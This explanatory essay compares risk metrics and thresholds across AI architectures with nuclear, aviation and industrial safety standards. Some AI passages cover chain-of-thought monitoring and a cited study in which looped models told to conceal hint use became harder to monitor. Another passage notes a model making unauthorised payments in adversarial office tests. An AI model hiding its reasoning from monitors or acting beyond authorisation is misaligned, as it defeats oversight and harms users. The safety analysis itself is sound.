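# Designing risk metrics and thresholds for AI systems of differing architectures

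## What a risk metric and a threshold are, and how AI designs differ

A risk metric is a quantity that measures how dangerous a system is, such as expected deaths per year or the success rate on a dangerous task. A threshold is a value of that metric at which the operator must file a report, add a safeguard, or stop. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such thresholds for decades. AI developers began publishing their own in 2023, but AI systems differ in architecture, and a threshold chosen for one architecture may not make sense for another.

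Two imaginary models both succeed on 60% of the tasks in a test of breaking into computer networks. Model A works through each task in English sentences that an observer can read. Model B does nearly all of that work in internal numbers and outputs only the commands to run. It is difficult to decide whether the same limit should apply to both.

Judged by their scores alone, models A and B are equally dangerous. But if the developer runs each as an online service, with a second program monitoring for attacks, the monitor can often detect A's plan in its readable reasoning before the first harmful command. B reveals only its commands, so the same safeguard removes less of the danger and B's expected harm is higher. If the developer instead releases both models for download, a criminal running A at home won't use a monitor, so A's readable reasoning protects nobody and the two models are again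 about equally dangerous. Whether the same limit suits both models therefore depends on whether it limits the score or the expected harm, and partly on facts unrelated to their internals, such as how they are released.

Model B is an exaggeration, though less of one than it used to be. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the tasks OpenAI's Astra model gets right about half the time without written reasoning are ones that take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra's written reasoning gives a monitor less information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol and Astra aren't a real-life Model A and Model B, however, because Astra is also much better at cyberattacks.

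### Risk, metrics and limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows international standards in defining risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Koessler and colleagues observed that AI companies, when setting limits, mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a large-scale harm and paid little attention to how probable that was, which can make a limit stricter than the actual risk warrants.

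An aviation rule they cite shows how the terms fit together. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The metric is the probability of such a failure per flight-hour, and the threshold is one in a billion. The acceptance criterion is the rule for judging whether a level of risk is tolerable, which here is that the estimated probability must not exceed the threshold. Some acceptance criteria contain no number. Under the British principle "as low as reasonably practicable", a remaining risk is tolerable once the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A threshold can also be used for something other than acceptance, such as deciding when a company must notify a regulator, without settling whether the risk is tolerable.

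Nobody can measure expected harm directly before it happens, so people use a surrogate metric, an easier quantity to measure that stands in for harm. Its usefulness depends on how well the assumed relationship between the two holds. For AI, people usually assume that computing power leads to capability and capability leads to harm, but both relationships can change. A new training method may produce more capability from the same computing power. The same capability may do more harm if more people have access to it and wish to misuse it, or less if society has prepared.

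A design-neutral metric, which nuclear regulators call "technology-inclusive", keeps its meaning when the system is built differently. Deaths per year is design-neutral, but the number of layers in a neural network is not, because some models run the same layers several times and it is unclear whether to count each layer once or once per pass. A metric can fail to be design-neutral in two ways. It can become undefined, as "share of written reasoning that a monitor flags" does for a model that writes none. It can also remain easy to calculate while its connection to harm changes, which is worse because the change is harder to notice.

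### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

AI policy uses thresholds at each point along that chain.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. Developers can forecast the figure before training begins, without running a test, which makes it suitable for picking out models that deserve a closer look. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, supports compute thresholds only for this initial screening. It warns that they can miss small dangerous models while giving evaluators too many large harmless ones to check. A change of architecture could make compute thresholds less reliable. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s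 Astra model…*, mentions studies in which models that reuse their layers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If even part of that saving applies to training, a threshold set for standard models is too high for models that reuse their layers.

A capability threshold describes what a model or system can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find what the company calls "previously unknown security flaws", and ways to exploit them, across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach this level. Capability thresholds are meant to trigger safeguards, which for Astra included stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved parameters and monitoring of its work even inside the company. These thresholds are the most common sort in developers' safety policies, largely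 because a developer can test for them. However, a test can't separate models that all get the maximum score. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the model scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench, but two models with that score may differ greatly in ability.

A risk threshold specifies a likelihood and a severity of harm. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Of the three types of threshold, only this one directly sets how much risk is too much, so it is the natural choice for judging whether a risk is acceptable. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, frontier companies (those building the most capable general-purpose models) did not appear to have any risk thresholds. They advised against relying on risk thresholds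 alone because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum describes one hybrid approach, which it credits to Meta, that starts with a list of intolerable outcomes and then tests whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to one of them.

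### The designs

The most basic type of language model is a dense transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each applying its own mathematical operations. The stack outputs a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again. "Dense" means that the model uses all its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to process every token.

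In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Each token therefore uses only some of the parameters, so the model can be very large and still need only modest computation per token.

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. This text is fed back into the model's first layer as input, so later steps can build on it. Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens behaviour that led to good results. The underlying model may be a dense transformer or a mixture of experts.

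A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. One of ByteDance's Ouro models has 48 layers and runs through them four times by default, for 192 layers' worth of computation. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes models whose operator can choose the number of loops at run time without changing any parameters. A looped model produces no readable output between loops, but it can still write a chain of thought, token by token. Kahn reports that Astra uses looping in part of its architecture, and that OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

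Continuous latent reasoning removes the words themselves. Where a reasoning model would write a token and read it back, this design feeds back a vector of internal numbers, for as many steps as the task takes. Meta's COCONUT is an early example. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, regard large models of this type as especially concerning, because each extra step lengthens the stretch of computation that nobody can read. (Opaque serial depth, a term from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, is the length of the longest such stretch.)

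A text diffusion model revises a whole block of text at once rather than writing from left to right. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and usually revises it 12 to 16 times before it settles. Later words can influence earlier ones, and between revisions the model carries forward its draft tokens, along with vectors that people can't read directly.

An agent is a model together with software that lets it take actions such as browsing the internet, running code, or working with other agents. Any of the language models above can be part of an agent.

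The learned perception component of an automated vehicle is unlike the other designs. It is a neural network that turns camera, radar or laser data into a list of objects and their positions, which other software then uses to steer and brake. It performs one narrow task and produces no written reasoning. Whether a missed pedestrian leads to a death depends on the rest of the car.

### What can change while the architecture stays the same

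These labels describe different properties of a system. "Mixture of experts" and "looped" refer to architecture, which is how the model's computation is arranged. "Reasoning model" mostly refers to training, and "agent" refers to tools. Systems also differ in whether they are kept for internal use, offered to vetted customers, open to the public through an interface, or released as downloadable weights (the model's parameters). Any of these factors can change risk while the others stay fixed, so a finding about "looped models" or "agents" may actually be due to another factor.

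Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, came close to varying architecture alone. They ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops, keeping each model's parameters the same. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer, presented as the user's guess; in the other three, it contained a condition the model should take into account. A second model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on this information. In one version of the test, the prompt also told the model to conceal it.

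With that instruction, going from four loops to eight cut the smaller model's monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science. The score fell less on an engineering task and showed no consistent decline on the other five. On most tasks, the models answered about as well as before. This is the closest measured case to Models A and B, because the parameters were the same and success was similar, but the reasoning was less readable. However, the models were small, the questions were mostly harmless, and the effect appeared when the prompt asked for concealment. When Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is noisier because the models also differed in training.

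Training can matter as much as architecture. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found the diffusion model about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, the conventional model Google adapted it from. They attribute this partly to specific training choices and warn that different training, such as heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only final results, might make the model's internal states much more opaque. A reassuring result for one diffusion model therefore may not hold for another.

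Even the instructions given to a model can change its measured risk. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, which testers had deliberately made treacherous, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, 18.8% of the time. The rate was 8.0% when the model had a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. How a model is released also matters, because it determines who controls the safeguards. OpenAI can monitor Astra's use of tools on its own servers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't count on the people who download them to monitor its use.

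### Three answers

One answer to the puzzle is to set a single limit on harm for every design, since society presumably cares how many people a system hurts, however its layers are arranged. Models A and B would face the same ceiling on expected harm, and B's developer would have to make up for the weaker monitoring, perhaps by restricting access more tightly. Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds "future-proof" for roughly this reason. A regulator can fix the tolerable risk and leave the choice of safeguards open. However, the harm estimate often comes from the company that wants to release the model, which has an incentive to keep the estimate low.

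Another answer is that each design needs its own metrics. A developer relying on Model A's chain of thought should measure how informative that text is. That measurement would be close to useless for Model B, where the developer would need to know how much B can do unobserved and whether its actions alone would reveal an attack. Sheffield and colleagues argue similarly that companies should track and report opaque serial depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. I expect most defenders of a common harm limit to accept this, up to a point, since they need such measurements to estimate harm. The disagreement is over whether anyone can convert the separate measurements into a common unit. If not, each design will have its own limits as well as its own metrics.

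Sceptics argue that numerical limits are not yet meaningful for general-purpose AI. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit, gives the main reasons: the systems are new and constantly changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to list. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a fair reply to the point about novelty but a weaker one to the point about generality, since a reactor has one purpose and a known stock of dangerous material.

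The sceptical case applies only to putting a number on the probability of harm, so FLOP counts and test scores can still be used as triggers for closer scrutiny. It is also weaker for the perception component in a car, where the task is fixed and engineers can count collisions per kilometre.

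## Choosing a metric that survives a change of design: the case of nuclear reactors

For most of its history, American nuclear regulation has dealt with one basic design, the light-water reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, came to measure the danger of these plants with quantities that refer to their parts. Companies now want to build reactors that those quantities don't fit, including some with liquid fuel and some with a few thousandths of the usual power. In March 2026 the NRC finished new licensing rules, Part 53, for reactors of any type. Most of the difficulties in making a risk metric design-neutral came up while it was writing them.

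### Core damage and large releases

A light-water reactor holds solid uranium fuel in metal tubes and cools it with ordinary water. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and radioactive material escapes from it. That material reaches people outside only if it also gets through the steel vessel and pipes around the core, and then through a containment building.

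Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage a reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency counts only those accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material also escapes the containment before people nearby have time to evacuate. The NRC's usual benchmarks for light-water reactors are less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years and less than one large early release in 100,000 years.

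Engineers estimate both frequencies with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that lists the chains of failures that could cause an accident and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. A Level 1 assessment stops at damage to the core, and a Level 2 assessment continues to the release of radioactive material. A Level 3 assessment also estimates the doses people receive and the resulting deaths, which requires data on weather, population and evacuation.

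Both metrics are surrogates for harm to the public. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the containment kept in nearly all the radioactive material, so core damage does not always mean public harm. Draffin (2024) explains in *U.S. Nuclear Industry Council Perspectives on Risk Metrics* that the surrogates are attractive because they let operators avoid a full Level 3 assessment.

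In a typical molten-salt reactor, the fuel circulates as part of a hot liquid salt, so "core melt" describes normal operation. The NRC (2026), replying to public comments on Part 53, accepted that "core damage" may be impossible to define meaningfully for such a reactor. The problem is milder for some gas-cooled reactors. Their fuel consists of tiny grains, each with its own protective coating, and the coatings fail grain by grain, so someone would have to decide what share of failed grains counts as damage.

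### From background risk to a yearly limit

To find a metric that does apply to these reactors, one can go up a level, to the harm that the surrogates stand in for. The NRC had already put a number on that. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission's recommendations led it to write down how safe it expected reactors to be, and its 1986 policy statement said that nuclear plants should cause no significant additional risk to the people living near them. Two quantitative health objectives give this a numerical form:

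- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactors, retells how NRC staff turned these percentages into yearly limits in a report called NUREG-1860. They took an American's risk of dying in an accident to be 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or 1 in 2,000. Motor vehicles accounted for about half of that in the 1970s data behind the figure. They took the risk of dying of cancer to be 2 × 10⁻³ per year, or 1 in 500. The limits are then:

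- Prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or 1 in 2 million.
- Fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or 1 in 500,000.

Nothing in this calculation is specific to reactors. Draffin points out that one could use the same limits to compare very different technologies, including non-nuclear ones.

They do depend on background risk, which changes. White found that the American rate of accidental death had risen to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ by 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Putting that figure into the formula would let reactors impose about a third more risk on their neighbours, and a rise in overdoses is not a good reason to allow that. White suggests that overdoses may not belong among the accidents to which people are "generally exposed".

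The cancer death rate, by contrast, has fallen to about 1.4 × 10⁻³ per year, so the NRC's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is now 0.14% of the average background. For Asian and Pacific Islander Americans, who die of cancer less often, the limit is about 0.22% of their background. White calls the older, higher cancer figure conservative, but the opposite seems true, since a higher background produces a looser limit. Anyone who ties a threshold to background risk has to decide whose background to use and whether to update it.

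### From the yearly limit to the reactor

A neighbour's yearly risk of prompt death is a sum over all the accidents that could cause one. For each accident, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the release by the chance that it kills a given neighbour. To get a benchmark that operators could use without doing this for every accident, NRC staff replaced the sum with a single worst case: the containment fails early and on a large scale, before effective evacuation. They took the chance of death from a Level 3 assessment of one plant, Surry in Virginia, where it was 3 × 10⁻², or 3%. Dividing the health limit by this chance gives the highest tolerable frequency of large early releases:

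5 × 10⁻⁷ per year ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The staff rounded this down to 10⁻⁵, the one in 100,000 years mentioned above.

For core damage they used the cancer limit. The worst release in the Surry assessment gave a person within ten miles a 4 × 10⁻³ chance, or 0.4%, of dying of cancer as a result. The staff also assumed that the containment always fails once the core is damaged, which means a conditional probability of 1:

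2 × 10⁻⁶ per year ÷ (1 × 0.004) = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year

They rounded this down to 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 years.

*Risk Metrics for Advanced Reactors* (Thornsbury, 2024) checks the first calculation by running it in reverse. If a plant has one large early release every 100,000 years on average, and each release has a 3% chance of killing a given neighbour, that neighbour's risk of death is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is below the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The same check for cancer gives 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year, a fifth of the cancer limit.

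White objects that the staff's method assumes that a single accident dominates the risk, which wasn't true at Surry. The accident behind the 3% figure contributed only 8% of the plant's early-death risk, and the one behind the 0.4% figure about 0.2% of its cancer risk. This matters less than it might seem. Treating every release as though it were as deadly as the worst one can only overstate the total, whichever accident dominates. (The Surry assessment did contain a slightly deadlier release, at 3.4%. Using it would have given about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the rounding covers the difference.)

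The benchmark's drawback is that it is stricter than the health limit. The early-death risks that White lists for Surry add up to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per year, roughly thirty times below that limit. Such a large margin causes little difficulty when existing plants can meet the benchmark anyway.

### The step that breaks

The limits of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ apply to any reactor, but the 3% and the 0.4% are specific to a plant that produces 2,441 megawatts of heat, with a particular stock of radioactive material and way of failing.

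White's example is a microreactor that produces 5 megawatts of heat, nearly 500 times less, and holds far less radioactive material. If a release from it were a hundred times less likely to kill a neighbour, the same health limit would permit a hundred times as many releases, and the benchmark of one in 100,000 years would be a hundred times too strict. For some designs, this calculation fails. In a public comment to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, discussed microreactors whose designers expect no credible accident to give anyone offsite a radiation dose above 100 rem. (An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.) NUREG-1860 used 100 rem as the lowest dose that causes early death. If no accident can reach that dose, the chance of early death is zero, and dividing by zero gives no limit on releases, so only the cancer objective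 still constrains such a plant.

Core damage frequency can also understate a plant's risk. Some molten-salt designs draw radioactive gases out of the fuel and hold them in separate tanks. Even if engineers agreed on a definition of core damage for such a plant, the core damage frequency wouldn't include leaks from the tanks.

Core damage frequency therefore fails to be design-neutral in both possible ways. It may be undefined for a molten-salt reactor. Engineers can still calculate it just as easily for a microreactor with solid fuel, but a given value no longer implies the same risk to people living nearby.

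### Judging accidents by frequency and dose

One replacement describes each accident by its frequency and the dose it would give someone at the plant's boundary, without referring to the reactor's parts. NEI 18-04, guidance that the Nuclear Energy Institute published in 2019, uses this approach. The NRC later endorsed it for reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant. The guidance sorts accidents into classes by frequency and sets a frequency-consequence target that allows higher doses for rarer events.

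| Class of event | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more often | 0.1 rem for a yearly event, rising to 1 rem for events rarer than 1 in 10 |
| Design basis event | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | From 1 rem up to 25 rem |
| Beyond design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million | From 25 rem up to 750 rem |

The fixed points on the line come from older rules. One rem is the bottom of the range in which US guidance recommends sheltering or evacuation. Twenty-five rem is the traditional American dose limit for design-basis accidents, the severe accidents that a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle. Part 53 keeps that limit, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. At the far end of the line, a dose of 750 rem would probably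 be fatal, and its maximum frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, the health objective for prompt death.

The target is more a design tool than a pass mark. The NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive Content-of-Application Methodology to Inform the Licensing Basis* (2024) lists three uses of NEI 18-04: choosing which events to analyse, classifying equipment by its importance to safety, and judging whether the plant has enough layers of protection. If a plant relies on a pump to keep a design basis event below the target line, the pump has to meet the strictest quality requirements. The same reasoning applies to a drain tank in a molten-salt reactor, a component that light-water reactors don't have.

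Checking accidents against the line one at a time leaves a loophole. An accident with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and a dose of 50 rem, twice the target, would fail. But an analyst could split it into ten variants, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. A straight line between the table's points on a logarithmic chart gives a target of about 110 rem at that frequency, so all ten variants would pass even though the plant is no safer. NEI 18-04 addresses this by grouping similar accidents into families and by adding limits on the plant's total risk, two of which are the quantitative health objectives. The line helps engineers see which accidents need attention, but the limit on overall harm still comes from the 1986 policy.

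### A common metric above design-specific ones

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, has tried to keep the convenience of surrogates without tying them all to one design. *EPRI Research on Risk Metrics for Advanced Reactors* (Thornsbury, 2025) describes a scheme that uses the same public safety metric for every reactor, with lower-level metrics that vary by design.

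The common metric is the expected yearly frequency of accidents that give someone at the boundary more than a set dose. EPRI suggests 5 rem (50 millisieverts), which covers most definitions of when people offsite would need to take emergency action. Thornsbury rejected the existing "large early release" metric, partly because definitions of "large" vary and "early" depends on what happens offsite, such as how quickly people evacuate. Measuring the radioactivity released was no better, because different fuels contain different mixtures of substances and someone would have to choose which to count. A dose means the same thing whichever reactor it comes from. The metric also covers every source of radioactive material on the site, so a leak from a molten-salt plant's gas tanks would count.

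Each design has its own preventive metric beneath it, for the loss of control of radioactive material. In a light-water reactor this can still be core damage frequency. In a molten-salt reactor it might be the frequency with which fuel salt escapes from its vessel. These metrics cover failures that occur before anything leaves the site, while operators can still act. They also support defence in depth, the principle of having several layers of protection. A plant with an excellent containment could meet a limit on offsite dose even if its core were often damaged, but few regulators would be satisfied with that.

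The scheme's remaining component is a justification that connects the common metric to high-level objectives such as the NRC's, including the assumptions and plant-specific information needed to do so. The old benchmarks lacked this justification for any plant unlike Surry.

EPRI has not settled on a limit for its common metric. Thornsbury notes that no existing target matches the metric, and that different designs may need different limits because their largest possible releases differ. The metric measures how often accidents cause a dose above 5 rem, but not how far above. If one reactor's worst accident barely exceeds that dose and another's exceeds it a hundredfold, but both happen equally often, the two plants get the same score despite very different risks. A metric defined the same way for every design can therefore still need different thresholds.

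### What Part 53 requires

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write technology-inclusive licensing rules. Until then the NRC had used the quantitative health objectives only to inform its decisions, but the staff's early drafts would have made them a legal requirement. Draffin, whose industry council opposed making them compulsory, still gives a good argument for using the objectives: they have been the NRC's answer to "how safe is safe enough?" for almost forty years, and anyone proposing a substitute would have to answer that question again.

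The agency's four commissioners at the time unanimously rejected the requirement, and in March 2024 they told the staff to remove it. One reason to agree with them, which White gives, is that an applicant effectively needs a detailed PRA to show that a plant meets the health objectives. The requirement would therefore favour one method of showing safety, even though it is neutral between reactors. The designer of a small, simple reactor might have an easier method, such as analysing the worst credible accident and showing that the dose is low.

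Stein (2022), in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, also argued that variation in ordinary cancer rates would hide a risk as small as the objectives allow. Rough arithmetic supports this. Among 100,000 people living within ten miles of a plant, about 142 would die of cancer each year at the 2022 American rate, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 12. A plant exactly at the limit would add one death every five years. No health survey could detect the extra deaths from a plant at the limit, or even from one at ten times the limit. Draffin replies that PRA is mature enough to calculate the risk, and that uncertainty about the effects of low doses can affect other metrics too. That is a reasonable defence of the health objectives, but it implies that the evidence of compliance will always be a calculation.

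Under the final rule, which the NRC published on 30 March 2026, each applicant proposes one or more "comprehensive risk metrics" and a threshold for each, called a "risk performance objective", and the NRC decides whether they are acceptable. Comprehensive metrics should approximate the plant's total risk from all hazards and in all modes of operation. The commissioners' 2024 instructions also called for applicants to explain their method and its key assumptions. Applicants may still use the health objectives, or core damage and large early release frequencies where those make sense.

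The NRC also loosened the requirement for PRA. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had asked for a wider range of methods, in line with a 2024 law that mentions alternatives to PRA. According to the NRC's *Part 53* summary page, the final rule lets applicants use PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination.

Critics objected to this flexibility. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis from the think tank where Stein worked, says that the rule does not clearly define "safe enough" and introduces comprehensive risk metrics without a baseline to judge them against. Commenters had made similar objections to the draft. One argued that the NRC could end up holding similar applicants to different standards. The same commenter thought it unrealistic for a company to devise a new metric and get it approved within a single application, when the NRC's own metrics had taken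 years, so companies would fall back on the health objectives, making them compulsory in practice. Another commenter feared that such a subjective requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones.

The NRC replied that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough'". Adequate protection, the legal standard for a licence, depends on all the rules together, including dose limits and defence in depth. The older regulations never defined it with a number either. Companies that want certainty can use the health objectives. The agency also refused to move the metric from the rule to optional guidance because it considers the requirement a foundation of the new framework.

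The comparison with the older regulations is the weakest part of this reply. As Commissioner Crowell pointed out when voting on the draft, the older rules didn't need a measure of total risk because they contained many specific engineering requirements that together made the case for safety. Part 53 drops some of these, such as the single-failure criterion, which concerns whether safety systems can still work when one component fails. The NRC's reason is that the new risk evaluations address the same issues. If so, the case for safety depends more on those evaluations than before, and the threshold for passing them matters more.

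The NRC's better argument is that guidance can supply what the rule leaves out. In August 2026 it issued a draft guide to acceptable metrics and objectives and invited comments until 21 September (NRC, *Draft Regulatory Guide*, 2026). The final guide will answer much of the critics' complaint if it contains worked examples with numbers for several kinds of reactor, but it will prove them right if it mostly repeats that applicants may propose what they like.

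### What the AI counterparts would be

The pattern to test on AI combines a single limit on harm for all designs, surrogate metrics for each design, and a written argument that links those metrics to the limit. An AI version would start from a limit defined without reference to the model's internals, such as a maximum yearly probability that a system contributes to more than a certain number of deaths.

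The NRC's limits apply to one plant and the people near it, but a model has no neighbourhood and can run as millions of copies. A limit per copy would let the total harm grow with the number of copies, so it would be better for the limit to cover all use of a model over a year. A counterpart to EPRI's common metric could be the frequency of incidents that force someone outside the company to take emergency action, such as a hospital shutting down its network. This metric would apply equally to a chatbot, an agent or a car. Like EPRI's metric, it would have the weakness of counting all incidents equally, though some would be far worse than others.

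The surrogates would depend on the design and on how the developer releases it. For a reasoning model whose developer relies on monitoring its chain of thought, one candidate is the share of planned attacks that the monitor misses. For a model that reasons in internal vectors, the surrogate could be the share missed by a monitor with access only to the model's actions. For a model with downloadable weights, the useful measure is how much the model helps an attacker who has removed its safeguards. For a car's perception component, the surrogate could be the number of pedestrians missed per million kilometres.

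The linking argument would use the same kind of division that NRC staff applied to the Surry figures. The imaginary Models A and B are equally good at hacking but differ in how much of their reasoning people can read. Suppose the limit is one successful major attack in ten years, and every attempted attack succeeds unless a monitor stops it. If the monitor misses 5% of attempts with Model A, the limit allows two attempts a year (0.1 ÷ 0.05). If it misses 50% with Model B, the limit allows one attempt every five years (0.1 ÷ 0.5). If the developer releases both models for download, nothing stops the attempts, and the limit for each is one in ten years. The same limit on harm therefore produces limits on attempts that vary twentyfold.

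The numbers are invented, and the comparison with reactors is weakest when it comes to finding real ones. NRC staff could take their 3% from an assessment based on the physics of heat and airborne particles, weather records, and experience with pumps and valves. An AI developer has much less to go on. AI systems also face attackers who adapt, a problem that containment buildings have only with sabotage. These attackers look for whatever the monitor misses, so a miss rate of 5% before release may be 30% a few months later.

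The developer of a small reactor can take a shortcut by showing that even the worst accident would do little harm. The same shortcut may work for a pedestrian detector, because the damage is limited by the number of cars that use it and how fast they drive. Nobody knows how to set such a limit for a general-purpose model, so its developer has to argue from probabilities.

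## Setting the number: acceptable-risk criteria in other industries

Nuclear regulators set their limit as a share of the risks people already face. Other industries use that method and three others: fixing an absolute limit, requiring a new system to be no worse than an old one, and weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Many rules mix these methods. The resulting numbers have different units of exposure, such as an hour of flight, a year of one person's life or a year at one factory, which is easy to miss because nearly all of them are small powers of ten. Copying a number without its unit can make a limit thousands of times too strict or too lax.

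### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation regulators sort failures of an aircraft's systems by their effects and give each class a maximum probability. These are the classes in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on airliners from the US Federal Aviation Administration:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
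| Major | Distress or injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators began with the accident record, which showed about one severe accident per million flight-hours. They estimated roughly that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of these, so they allowed such faults one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions (combinations of failures that could destroy it) and gave each an equal share:

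10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The count of 100 conditions was an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each at the limit, its total risk would be ten times what the regulators intended. So the limit on total risk is design-neutral, but whether one in a billion per condition achieves it depends on how many conditions the design has. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators plan to apply the same one-in-a-billion figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities, although the count of 100 was meant for a large conventional aircraft.

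The FAA also defines the permitted probability of a catastrophic failure condition in words, as one so low that the condition is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. The numerical limit roughly fits this definition. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, one condition at the limit would occur 0.3 times on average. All 100 conditions together would occur 30 times, which no regulator would accept, but the FAA doesn't rely on the number alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, and a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't accepted if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency adds that the figures are not goals for the accident rate.

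### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, and standards derived from it cover chemical plants, trains and cars. It rates individual safety functions, such as a sensor, a controller and a valve that together stop the flow into a tank when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, which use different units for functions that act rarely and functions that act often or all the time.

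| Level | Chance of failing when needed (functions needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (all others) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

To choose a level, an engineer works backwards from a tolerable accident frequency. Suppose the pressure in the tank would get dangerously high once in 10 years, and the company tolerates a burst once in 50,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3. The standard defines the band of failure rates for each level, but it doesn't set the tolerable accident frequency.

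On this scale, an AI monitor that misses 5% of attacks would be at level 1, and one that misses half would not reach any level. For the hourly rates, the expected number of failures also grows with the number of copies. At one dangerous failure per billion hours, a single controller would fail about once in 114,000 years, but a million controllers would together produce a failure about every six weeks.

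### No worse than the existing system

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new rail system to carry no more total risk than an equivalent system already in service. They take the limit from the existing system's accident record, in whatever unit suits the comparison, often deaths per passenger-kilometre. Because the rule compares totals, a driverless metro may have more accidents at its doors than the existing system if it has sufficiently fewer collisions.

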